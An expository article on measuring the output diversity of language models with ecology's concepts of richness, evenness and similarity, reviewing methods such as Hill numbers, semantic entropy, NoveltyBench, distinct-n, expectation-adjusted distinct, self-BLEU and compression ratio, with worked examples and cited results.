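# Measuring output diversity in language models with the tools of ecology

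## What output diversity means and what ecology learned about measuring it

The output diversity of a language model is how varied a set of its outputs is. The set may contain many answers to one prompt or answers to many prompts. Researchers measure output diversity to compare models, to see how a stage of training changes a model, and to choose settings for generating text. They usually want a single number. Ecologists have wanted such a number for the species in a forest or a pond since at least the 1940s. In both cases, things fall into kinds, some kinds are more common than others, and some kinds resemble each other more than others do.

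### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text and the process repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can draw different tokens at any step, and because each new token depends on the text so far, a one-word difference near the start can lead to a different story.

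A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, higher ones spread it out, and at zero the program always takes the most likely token. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to roughly 73, 23 and 4 percent. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a temperature of 0.6 and drew 16 outputs for each prompt. A diversity score depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so scores from different temperatures are not comparable.

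Most models in use are trained in two phases. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. For Olmo 3, the family of open models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, this phase began with about 6 trillion tokens. A base model can continue a document plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The second phase, post-training, makes the model useful and aligned, and it often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and rewards make successful answers more likely.

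Each of these stages makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so some loss of variety is unsurprising. Diversity collapse, which much of the literature calls mode collapse, is a fall in output diversity after post-training. Researchers have reported it in summarization, reasoning and open-ended writing, though the size of the fall depends heavily on the measure.

A novelist who asks a model for ten plots gains little from ten versions of one plot. For hard problems in mathematics or programming, people often sample many attempts and keep one that passes a test, or the answer that most attempts agree on. If all the attempts make the same mistake, they are no more useful than a single attempt. On contested moral and political questions, a model with one stock answer gives everyone who asks the same view.

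### Richness, evenness and similarity

Suppose someone asks a model ten times to suggest a dish for dinner. Each distinct dish is a type, a class of outputs that the researcher counts as the same, and corresponds to a species in ecology. A balanced model suggests lasagne, lentil curry, fish tacos, roast chicken and miso soup, twice each. Richness is the number of types present, here five.

A lasagne-heavy model names the same five dishes but suggests lasagne six times and each of the others once. Its richness is still five, but it has lower evenness, which is how equally the outputs spread over the types. An all-pasta model suggests lasagne, carbonara, macaroni cheese, ravioli and penne with tomato sauce, twice each. It matches the balanced model in both richness and evenness, but a guest would find the menu monotonous because the dishes are so alike. Similarity is how alike two types or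 outputs are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found the same three properties in discussions of diversity across ecology, economics and energy policy, and called them variety, balance and disparity. Variety is richness, balance is evenness, and disparity is the opposite of similarity. Stirling argues that each is necessary and none is sufficient. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals, so variety is not sufficient. Disparity is not sufficient either, because an electricity system that takes 90 percent of its power from one of three very different sources might reasonably rank below a system with equal shares from three more similar sources.

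Similarity also affects the count because someone must first decide which items are alike enough to be one type. In Stirling's example, renewable energy is one category or half a dozen, depending on whether wind, solar, hydro and tidal power are listed separately. Similarly, macaroni cheese with and without bacon could be counted as one dish or two.

Even once the types are settled, the definitions give no rule for trading one property against another. A model that suggests only three dishes, in a 4:3:3 ratio, has less richness than the lasagne-heavy model but more evenness. Of ecology's two standard indices for combining richness and evenness, Shannon's ranks the lasagne-heavy model as more diverse and Simpson's ranks the three-dish model as more diverse.

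### From dozens of indices to Hill numbers

Ecologists had the same problem. Fisher, Corbet and Williams proposed a diversity index in 1943, others borrowed measures from information theory in the 1950s, and the number of indices kept growing. *DAR (diversity–area relationship)* quotes a later description of this growth as an "explosive speciation" of diversity indices.

Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, complained that ecologists had defined species diversity in so many ways that the term now conveyed only "something to do with community structure". Hurlbert constructed two hypothetical communities of 100,000 individuals each and showed that two existing indices ranked them in opposite orders. He attributed the problem to ecologists not having stated how much richness should count against evenness. Because diversity had no agreed definition, there was no objective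 way to set the weights, and Hurlbert doubted that anyone would find one.

The proposed solution was to stop using the word "diversity" and measure quantities with a plain biological meaning. One was the probability that two individuals that meet belong to different species, which matters to an insect searching for its host plant. Another was the expected number of species in a sample of fixed size, which allows large and small collections to be compared fairly.

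Ecologists kept the word "diversity", but they eventually adopted a kind of measure that Hurlbert had described in the same paper. He noted that one can restate the chance of a mixed encounter as the number of equally common species that would give the same chance. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill published a family of such effective numbers, now called Hill numbers, in which a parameter q sets how much weight rare species receive. Ecologists could now explicitly choose the weighting that Hurlbert had found hidden inside each index, and every score was in units of species.

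Ecologists took decades to agree on how to measure diversity. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, trace the extensive use of Hill numbers to papers that Lou Jost published in 2006 and 2007. According to *Diversity from genes to ecosystems*, there was intense debate over how to divide diversity into components within and between places, after which contributors to a forum in the journal *Ecology* agreed that adopting Hill numbers was a first step towards consensus.

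The consensus on Hill numbers is incomplete. *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity* notes that ecologists still widely use plain richness and the Shannon and Simpson indices despite decades of valid criticism. Ricotta and Feoli object in principle to using Hill numbers for every question. Hill numbers rate a hundred equally common species as twice as diverse as fifty, which makes sense for conservation. For other questions, such as how a community responds to disturbance, a sixth species may matter much more than a 501st. In *From metrics to meaning*, Newman and Peres-Neto argue that choosing q is a value judgement and that no scientific fact determines the right q. They describe two communities, one with more species and the other with more even shares, whose ranking flips as q rises.

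Alroy (2025), in *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, doubts that evenness is a real property of nature. Using a database of 3,095 species inventories, Alroy found that removing the single most common species severely distorted evenness indices and the Hill numbers that take abundance into account. Alroy prefers to fit statistical models to the counts instead.

Newman and Peres-Neto's objection applies in full to language models, because a researcher who cares about rare, surprising answers has good reason to choose a different value of q from one who cares about the typical user's experience. Alroy's objection is weaker here, because people worry about models giving one answer most of the time, and a measure that is highly sensitive to the most common answer picks this up.

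### Where research on language stands

Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, examined how researchers in that field measure diversity. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for titles from January 2019 to 26 July 2024 that contain "diverse" or "diversity". They found 308 papers, discarded 39 as irrelevant and annotated the other 269. Only 188 of these quantify diversity, and together they use about 80 measures under more than 100 names.

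| What the measure captures | Papers |
|---|---|
| Richness alone | 78 |
| Average distance between pairs | 52 |
| Type-token ratio (distinct items divided by all items) | 43 |
| Entropy and related indices, which mix richness and evenness | 21 |
| Evenness alone | 3 |
| Distance together with richness or evenness | 0 |

A paper can appear in more than one row. The survey covers the diversity of datasets, annotators and much else, but papers most often measure the diversity of a system's outputs, as 86 of the 188 do.

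The three dinner models show the problem with these habits. All three have a richness of five. Average distance separates the balanced model from the other two, provided that the researcher compares all ten answers rather than the five dishes. If unrelated dishes lie at distance 1 and any two different pasta dishes at 0.75, the balanced model averages 0.89 over all pairs of answers. The lasagne-heavy model averages 0.67 because its repeated answers lie at distance zero from each other, and the all-pasta model also averages 0.67 because its dishes are similar. A low average distance therefore doesn't show whether a model keeps repeating one dish or spreads its answers over similar dishes.

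This calculation also qualifies the zero in the table. When a paper averages distances over raw outputs, Estève and colleagues treat every output as its own category, so their definition leaves no role for evenness. Repeated answers still lower the average, so the shares of the types affect the result, although nobody has chosen how large that effect should be.

Estève and colleagues divide ecology's history into three stages: a proliferation of measures, the "nonconcept" problem, and then debate and convergence. They place language research in the first two. As evidence, they cite the number of measures in use and the inconsistent naming, with researchers using several names for the same measure and the same name for different measures. Researchers also rarely justify their choice of measure or discuss its properties. About half of the measures do not fit Stirling's three dimensions. The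 type-token ratio is one of these, since a longer text can contain more distinct words and still score lower, and Estève and colleagues question whether it measures diversity at all.

Most of the papers also assume that diversity is good, though a few point out that a story calls for much more variety than a factual question. Estève and colleagues want researchers to state why they value diversity, what their types are and how they measure distance. They suggest Hill numbers as one inspiration for this debate, which the field has not yet had.

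The survey searched titles, so it may have missed relevant work, although the authors checked 100 further papers that use related words in the body of the text and found little that would change their framework. Its restriction to one archive, the Anthology, is a more important limit. For example, Friedman and Dieng published the Vendi Score, an effective number computed from the similarities between outputs, in a machine-learning journal outside the Anthology in 2023.

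The corpus also ends in July 2024, and ecology's tools have spread since. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses a Hill number to measure the range of claims that models make. It compares models at equal coverage, meaning that the samples account for the same share of what each model would produce. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses ecologists' distinction between diversity within a place and diversity between places to separate how much one model repeats itself from how similar different models' outputs are.

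Still, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, describe the measurement of diversity in language datasets as largely underexplored. Using an ecological formula also does not always add information. For example, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) applies a Hill number to groups of models, but every model in a group has equal weight, so the formula returns the number of models, which is richness.

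## Deciding when two outputs count as different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Five of the replies gave the names Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. A program that compares whole replies finds five types, because the wording around the name varies. A program that compares only the names finds four, or three if it ignores spaces. Someone comparing the style of the names might find just one, since they all suggest something pale and silvery. Eight people given the same prompt suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

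A researcher has to choose a rule for sorting outputs into types before counting the types. Many of these rules come from research on uncertainty, where people sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a sign of the model's uncertainty. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, separate the comparison of two answers from the formula that turns all the comparisons into a score. Researchers had mostly worked on the formula and borrowed the comparison from tools built for other tasks. When Hoche and colleagues replaced only the comparison, existing methods detected wrong answers better in 120 of 126 tests.

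### Exact strings

The simplest rule counts two outputs as the same type only if their text is identical. It takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time, and works reasonably well when answers are very short. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for example, reports that a model trained for diversity named 40 distinct shades in 100 answers to the prompt "Name a shade of blue", up from about 18 before that training.

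Exact string matching fails when a model can phrase one answer in several ways. It counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two types, so a wordy model looks more diverse than a terse one that gives the same answers. For outputs of a paragraph or more, nearly every sample is a new string, so the number of types is close to the number of samples.

### Answers that imply each other

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sort answers by meaning instead. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run might give a different one. Their method has three steps.

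1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments, changing only the random seed.
2. Sort the answers into clusters. The first answer starts a cluster. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and add it to a cluster if each of the two answers entails (logically implies) the other. If it matches none, it starts a new cluster.
3. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy: multiply each cluster's total by its natural logarithm, sum the results and reverse the sign.

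Entropy is zero when every answer falls in one cluster, and it rises with the number of clusters and the evenness of their shares. Many companies do not release their models' probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also define a discrete version that uses the fraction of answers in each cluster. If seven of ten answers name Paris, two name Lyon and one names Marseille, all in different words, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80. Counting each distinct string as a separate type would give ten types and an entropy of 2.30.

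The comparison in the second step has to take the question into account, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Farquhar and colleagues tested two models for detecting entailment. DeBERTa is a fairly small language model, fine-tuned on human-written sentence pairs to recognise entailment. GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose model, which they prompted to judge whether one answer entails the other.

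Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy was lower for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for entropy computed over exact wordings. This is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning removes noise, but the comparison measures how well entropy detects errors, so it tests the clusters only indirectly.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, had a person sort 100 answers to each of 131 questions that have several correct answers. Where the person found more than one type of answer, entailment clusters agreed with the human sorting on about 85 percent of pairs. Clusters based on distances between embeddings agreed on 82 percent at a narrow radius but only 66 percent at a wider one. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model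 Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94 percent clustering accuracy on short factual questions. Most of the errors came from splitting refusals, such as "I am not sure" and its longer variants, into separate types, which would make a model that declines to answer in many different wordings look diverse.

Entailment is also too strict about detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, where some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two types and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Hoche and colleagues measured this problem on 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths. The entailment model gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29, where 1 means equivalent. A general-purpose embedding model made the opposite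 mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that were identical except for a contradictory key fact.

As a replacement, Hoche and colleagues train an embedding model to place correct answers to a question close together and incorrect answers far from the correct ones. In their training data, they treat all correct answers to a question as equivalent. This works for the capital of France but not for prompts like "List a capital city in Africa", which diversity researchers tend to use.

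Long outputs are even harder to sort into types. Two stories almost never entail each other, so strict entailment would count every story as a separate type. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into individual claims.

The number of checks grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing all pairs of 100 answers in both directions takes 9,900 checks, although comparing each answer with one member per cluster takes far fewer if there are few clusters. Using a commercial model for the checks also makes results hard to repeat. McCabe and colleagues had to replace GPT-3.5 with a newer model because OpenAI had retired it.

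### How clusters chain

In strict logic, mutual entailment is transitive. If A and B entail each other, and B and C entail each other, then A and C do too, so answers always sort into groups that don't overlap. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of these methods, includes transitivity in its definition of a cluster. Transitivity also lets Farquhar and colleagues compare a new answer with only one member of each cluster. But a language model's judgements of entailment are estimates, and they may not be transitive.

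Loosening the rule makes the problem worse. In the biography experiments, DeBERTa missed some true matches, so Farquhar and colleagues let two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Consider how this rule treats three dates:

- A: 1 October 1998
- B: 1998
- C: 5 March 1998

A and C each match B because a full date entails its year, but A and C contradict each other. If A is sampled first, B joins its cluster and C starts another, which makes two types. If B is sampled first, A and C both join its cluster, which makes one type. The strict rule gives three types in any order.

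Biologists have a similar difficulty with ring species. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring of mountains around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but rarely where its two ends meet in the south. Whether the ring holds one species or several depends on which populations a biologist compares.

The possible length of a chain depends on which member of a cluster each new output is compared with. If every new output must match the cluster's first member, any two members are at most two steps apart. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar rule but starts with the most probable outputs, so the result doesn't depend on the order of sampling. NoveltyBench compares each new output with a random member of each cluster, which allows longer chains.

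Chains can grow to any length when a researcher links every matching pair and counts the connected groups. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with pools of 990 ideas, linking two ideas when the similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.80. The number of distinct concepts was 47.8 percent of the number of ideas for GPT-4o with default settings and 98.8 percent for people. Chaining can only lower such a count, and it probably lowered the model's more, because the human ideas had very few links. It may therefore exaggerate the gap, but the direction is probably right, because the human ideas were also much more diverse by a second measure, which uses similarity without clusters.

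### A classifier trained on human judgements

NoveltyBench treats two outputs as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this definition, two stories with the same plot but different character names are the same type, although neither entails the other.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this definition, fine-tuned a DeBERTa classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79 percent in the main text and 71 percent in the appendix. They wrote or selected 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they drew ten outputs at temperature 1 and used the classifier to sort them into types. The main score, distinct-k, is richness, the number of types among k outputs.

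A second score, utility, also accounts for quality. It assumes a user who reads the outputs in order and, after each one, has an 80 percent chance of asking for another. An output's quality rating counts only if the output belongs to a new type. The table shows results for six of the 20 models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Types in ten outputs | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
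| Llama 3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models generally produced more types than large ones from the same family. Some of that variety was of little use. For example, Llama 3.2-1B produced the most types but had much lower utility than Gemma 2-2B.

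Eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 curated prompts as a human baseline. They all work or study at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat their variety as a rough lower bound for people in general. Their answers still varied more than those of most models tested. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The models were about as varied as the human group when they were shown their own earlier answers and asked for a different one.

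However, the baseline compares a group of people with one model. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one person asked the car question repeatedly would probably give the same answer each time. The comparison makes sense if the worry is that millions of users get the same advice, but much less sense if the model is supposed to stand in for a single adviser.

The classifier's errors also matter more than its accuracy suggests, because sorting ten outputs takes many comparisons. If it wrongly separated one matching pair in five, independently each time, a model that repeated a single idea ten times would score about 2.0 instead of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores below 2.0, so the error rate on obvious repeats is probably lower. Even so, small differences near the bottom of the table could come from the classifier. A trained classifier takes little compute to run, but labelling its training data takes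 considerable work, and it may be less accurate on new kinds of prompt.

### An LLM as judge

A researcher can also describe the sorting rule in a prompt and have a large language model (LLM) apply it. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists all the answers together, with instructions to ignore hedging and give each answer a group number. This takes one call, whereas pairwise entailment could take thousands, and the researcher can change the rule by editing the prompt.

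*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two errors a judge can make: splitting one answer across several groups, which inflates the apparent disagreement, and merging different answers, which hides it. How often these errors occur depends on the task. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to group the analogies in each set of ten by the domain they drew on, such as books or rivers. People who checked a tenth of the data agreed with the grouping in 95 percent of cases. The models that wrote the analogies averaged about two domains per set, even when the prompt asked for diverse analogies.

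Agreement was lower in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), where a judge and two experts scored 100 lists of five responses on how the responses grouped by meaning. The judge matched the experts' agreed score exactly for 66 percent of the lists and came within one point for 91 percent.

Some of this disagreement arises because diversity is hard to judge, even for people. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human annotators agreed with each other much less about diversity than about quality. The judge agreed with their combined verdict on diversity slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but slightly less often on quality. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the task. It sorts prompts into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For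 creative writing that might be a new plot or setting, and for a maths problem a new method. A single general instruction to the judge doesn't specify which kind of difference the researcher cares about.

### A program that checks the answer

In some domains, no judgement is needed. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two multiple-choice responses as equivalent if they select the same option, and two maths responses as equivalent if their final answers are mathematically equal. For code, a program can run two solutions on the same inputs and compare the results. These checks are fast and repeatable, and because they test for equality, two outputs that each match a third also match each other.

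One rule counts two outputs as different only if their final answers differ. It works only where a program can extract and compare the answers, and it ignores everything else in the output. Ten correct solutions to an equation count as one type whether they use one method or five. This rule suits a researcher measuring how often a model changes its answer, but not a teacher who wants to show a class several methods.

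### Coarse and fine sorting

The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between models. The all-pasta model from the dinner example suggests five pasta dishes twice each, while a three-dish model suggests lentil curry four times, fish tacos three times and miso soup three times. Suppose the all-pasta model always describes a given dish in the same words, and the three-dish model never repeats a sentence.

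| Two answers share a type if they have | All-pasta model | Three-dish model |
|---|---|---|
| the same wording | 5 types | 10 types |
| the same dish | 5 types | 3 types |
| the same kind of food | 1 type | 3 types |

The three-dish model is more diverse when outputs are grouped by wording, less diverse when they are grouped by dish, and more diverse when they are grouped by kind of food. The ranking reverses at the same two points when diversity is measured by entropy instead of a count. Merging types can never raise the count or the entropy, but it lowers some models' scores much more than others'.

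Taxonomists have long argued about when two organisms count as different species. In an 1857 letter, Charles Darwin wrote of "lumpers", who put varied organisms into a few broad species, and "hair-splitters", who recognise a new species for smaller differences. Zoologists long counted all giraffes as one species. In 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature recognised four, which added three species to the list of African mammals although the animals had not changed.

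Taxonomists can use evidence about which populations interbreed and how long they have been separate. There is less evidence for deciding whether two texts count as different, and the right level of detail depends on what the measurement is for. The difference between "1998" and "1 October 1998" is irrelevant in casual conversation but might decide a legal case. One sensible response is to report diversity at several levels, as biologists do when they count species, genera and families.

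*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much comparing outputs at a single level can miss. It studies automated research loops, in which an AI agent proposes an edit to a program, runs the edited program and keeps the edit if a score improves. The programs trained or prompted small language models, and the agent in the main experiments used Claude Opus 4.7.

He and colleagues compared the edits by text and by purpose. For text, they took the 20 most recent accepted edits and averaged the number of characters that must change to turn one edit into another, relative to length. For purpose, they sorted edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the data, the architecture or the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training). They derived these kinds from the logs of other systems and fixed them before running their own experiments.

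On an instruction-tuning task, the textual measure stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout. The entropy of the nine kinds of edit, however, fell from 1.76 at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300, equivalent to a fall from 5.8 equally common kinds to 3.3. The agent kept editing different lines but increasingly made the same kind of change. On a pretraining task, 74 percent of accepted edits at round 200 adjusted the optimizer or the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. Many of these edits were tiny, such as lengthening the warm-up from 200 steps to 220.

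By round 300, the average improvement on the loop's own score was 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on separate tests, so the narrowing was not simply a harmless result of the agent finding what works. The measures cover only accepted edits, so the narrowing reflects the acceptance test as well as the model. He et al. suggest that small adjustments pass that test more reliably than ambitious ones.

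To test whether the choice of the nine kinds had produced the result, He and colleagues sorted the same edits again with four broad kinds, with 17 narrow ones and with randomly drawn boundaries. Diversity fell every time. Expressed as a number of equally common kinds, it fell by 34 percent with four kinds, 44 percent with nine and 55 percent with 17.

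## Counting distinct words and phrases

Many researchers treat each distinct word or phrase as a type, rather than sorting whole outputs into types. They join all the outputs into one text and count the words and phrases in it. A program can do this quickly without a judge or a classifier, but the score depends heavily on the length of the text.

The basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. "Soup then salad" contains three 1-grams (single words), two 2-grams ("soup then" and "then salad") and one 3-gram.

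### Type-token ratio and distinct-n

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words) to 1940s research on children with communication disorders.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, brought a version of it to text generation. They wanted to fix chatbots that gave the same dull replies to everything. When they trained a standard model on film subtitles, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of its replies. To measure improvement they used a score now called distinct-n:

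distinct-n = number of distinct n-grams ÷ total number of words

Take two short texts:

- A: soup then salad or salad then soup
- B: soup then salad or soup then salad

Each text has seven words, four of them distinct, so distinct-1 is 4/7, or 0.57, for both. Text A has six distinct 2-grams, while Text B has four, because "soup then" and "then salad" each occur twice. Distinct-2 is 0.86 for A and 0.57 for B, so it detects a repeated phrase that distinct-1 misses.

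Some researchers divide by the number of n-grams instead of words, which changes these scores to 1.00 and 0.67. Estève and colleagues found that papers also use the name for the plain count of distinct n-grams.

A high score doesn't guarantee good replies. In Li and colleagues' tests on Twitter conversations, an older system based on machine translation scored 0.098 on distinct-1 and their best model scored 0.051, but human judges preferred their model's replies.

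### Why longer texts score lower

Li and colleagues divided the number of distinct words by the total number of words "to avoid favoring long sentences", but this favours short ones. A 50-word text with 40 distinct words has a distinct-1 of 0.80, while a 500-word text with 200 distinct words has a distinct-1 of 0.40, although it uses five times as many different words. As a text grows, words like "the" and "of" keep adding to the total but not to the number of distinct words.

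Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, measured this effect in six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text, each with over a billion words. The number of distinct words V grew with the total number of words L according to Heaps' law, V = αL^β, with β between 0.53 and 0.61. The type-token ratio is then αL^(β−1), which falls as L grows. At these exponents, a tenfold increase in L reduces the ratio to between 34 and 41 percent of its previous value.

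One of the collections, 41,418 English books from Project Gutenberg, has a type-token ratio of 0.0012. The chatbot that gave four stock replies a third of the time scored 0.0056, so by this measure it is more than four times as diverse as the books.

The equivalent mistake in ecology would be to divide the number of species found by the number of trees examined. This doesn't correct for sampling effort, because new species turn up less often as a botanist examines more trees. Suppose a forest has 100 equally common species. A random sample of 100 trees will contain about 63 of them, a ratio of 0.63, and a sample of 1,000 will contain practically all 100, a ratio of 0.10. A forest with only 50 equally common species would score 0.43 on a sample of 100 trees, so it would seem far more diverse than the first forest with a sample of 1,000.

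The bias matters in practice because developers can easily change the length of a model's outputs. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can appear to outperform others on distinct-n just by producing shorter outputs.

### Correcting for length

Liu and colleagues proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which divides the number of distinct words in a text by the number expected in a random text of the same length. The calculation assumes that every word in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position.

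1. The chance that a particular word does not appear at a given position is (V − 1)/V.
2. The chance that it appears nowhere in a text of C words is ((V − 1)/V)^C.
3. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 minus that.
4. Adding this up over all V words gives the expected number of distinct words, V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C].

If N is the number of distinct words actually observed, then

EAD = N ÷ (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

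Liu and colleagues recommend a common vocabulary size, such as the 30,522 of the language model BERT. A uniform draw of 50 words from that vocabulary would contain 49.96 distinct words on average, and a draw of 500 would contain about 496. The correction therefore has almost no effect at these lengths, and the two texts with distinct-1 scores of 0.80 and 0.40 have EAD scores of 0.80 and 0.40.

EAD wrongly assumes that all words are equally likely. In real language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank (Zipf's law), so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. Real texts therefore start repeating words almost at once, while a uniform draw rarely repeats any until it is thousands of words long. For very long texts, the expected number of distinct words levels off at V, so EAD becomes the number of distinct words divided by a constant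 and rises with length.

If distinct words follow Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.6, EAD falls as a text grows to about 29,000 words, then rises. Liu and colleagues checked its stability on sets of 2,000 sentences, which is 20,000 words at ten words a sentence. EAD changes little with length near that size, which may partly explain why it looked stable. Ten short answers to one prompt contain far fewer words, so their EAD would still fall as the answers got longer.

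Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised. On Twitter data, EAD still fell as texts got longer, and they advise checking how it behaves on a model's training data before using it. They also compared it with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. The rank correlation was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.65 on another. This is weak evidence about how well EAD corrects for length, because every system's replies averaged between 8 and 12 words. The raters also had instructions to allow for sentence length, which favours a measure designed to correct for it.

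Other corrections work better because they don't assume uniform word frequencies:

- **Samples of a fixed size.** The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes HD-D, a measure for comparing texts of different lengths. It calculates how many distinct words a random sample of fixed size would be expected to contain, which is Hurlbert's proposal for species and the idea behind rarefaction.
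- **Moving windows.** The moving-average type-token ratio averages the ratio over windows of, say, 50 words. It is insensitive to length but misses repetition between distant parts of the text.
- **Extrapolation.** *Measuring the diversity of data and metadata in digital libraries* (2023) estimates what the diversity would be with unlimited text. For the works of the playwright Lope de Vega, the estimate had almost no correlation with length (−0.08).
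- **Comparison at equal length.** *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each response against others of the same length, and reports which tenth of them it falls in. This also works for measures that favour long responses.

### Self-BLEU and compression ratio

Distinct-n pools all the outputs, so it doesn't distinguish phrases repeated within one output from phrases repeated across several. Self-BLEU compares the outputs with each other using BLEU, a machine translation metric. BLEU measures the share of a text's n-grams that also appear in one or more reference texts, usually for n from 1 to 4. It combines these shares into a score between 0 and 1 and penalises texts shorter than the references.

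Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, treat each output in turn as the text to be scored and all the others as references, then average the results. For a set S of outputs,

self-BLEU = (1 ÷ number of outputs) × the sum, over every output s, of BLEU(s, all of S except s)

A higher self-BLEU means less diversity. The choice of n, the maximum phrase length, can change which system looks more diverse. When Zhu and colleagues tested six text generators with phrases of up to two words, the scores lay between 0.92 and 0.97, and RankGAN looked slightly less diverse than TextGAN. With phrases of up to five words, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.78, and TextGAN looked clearly less diverse than RankGAN.

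The name "self-BLEU" also refers to two different calculations. Estève and colleagues describe it as an average over pairs of outputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues compare each output with all the others at once. In the second version, the score tends to rise with the number of outputs, because each added output gives the others more text to match. Both versions are slow for large sets because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of outputs.

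Compression ratio is much faster. A researcher joins the outputs into one file and compresses it with a standard program such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short references to their earlier occurrences:

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher compression ratio means less diversity. But gzip only finds repeats within about 32 kilobytes of each other, so it misses more distant ones in a large file.

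### Which scores are redundant

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares these scores on news summaries by six language models and by journalists, using 500 articles from each of two datasets. It also scores the full articles and their first three sentences. The table shows compression ratios for one dataset and includes three of the six models. For the last column, Shaib and colleagues cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article.

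| Text | Average words | Compression ratio | Ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Journalists' summary | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summary | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Flan-T5 summary | 64 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| StableLM summary | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

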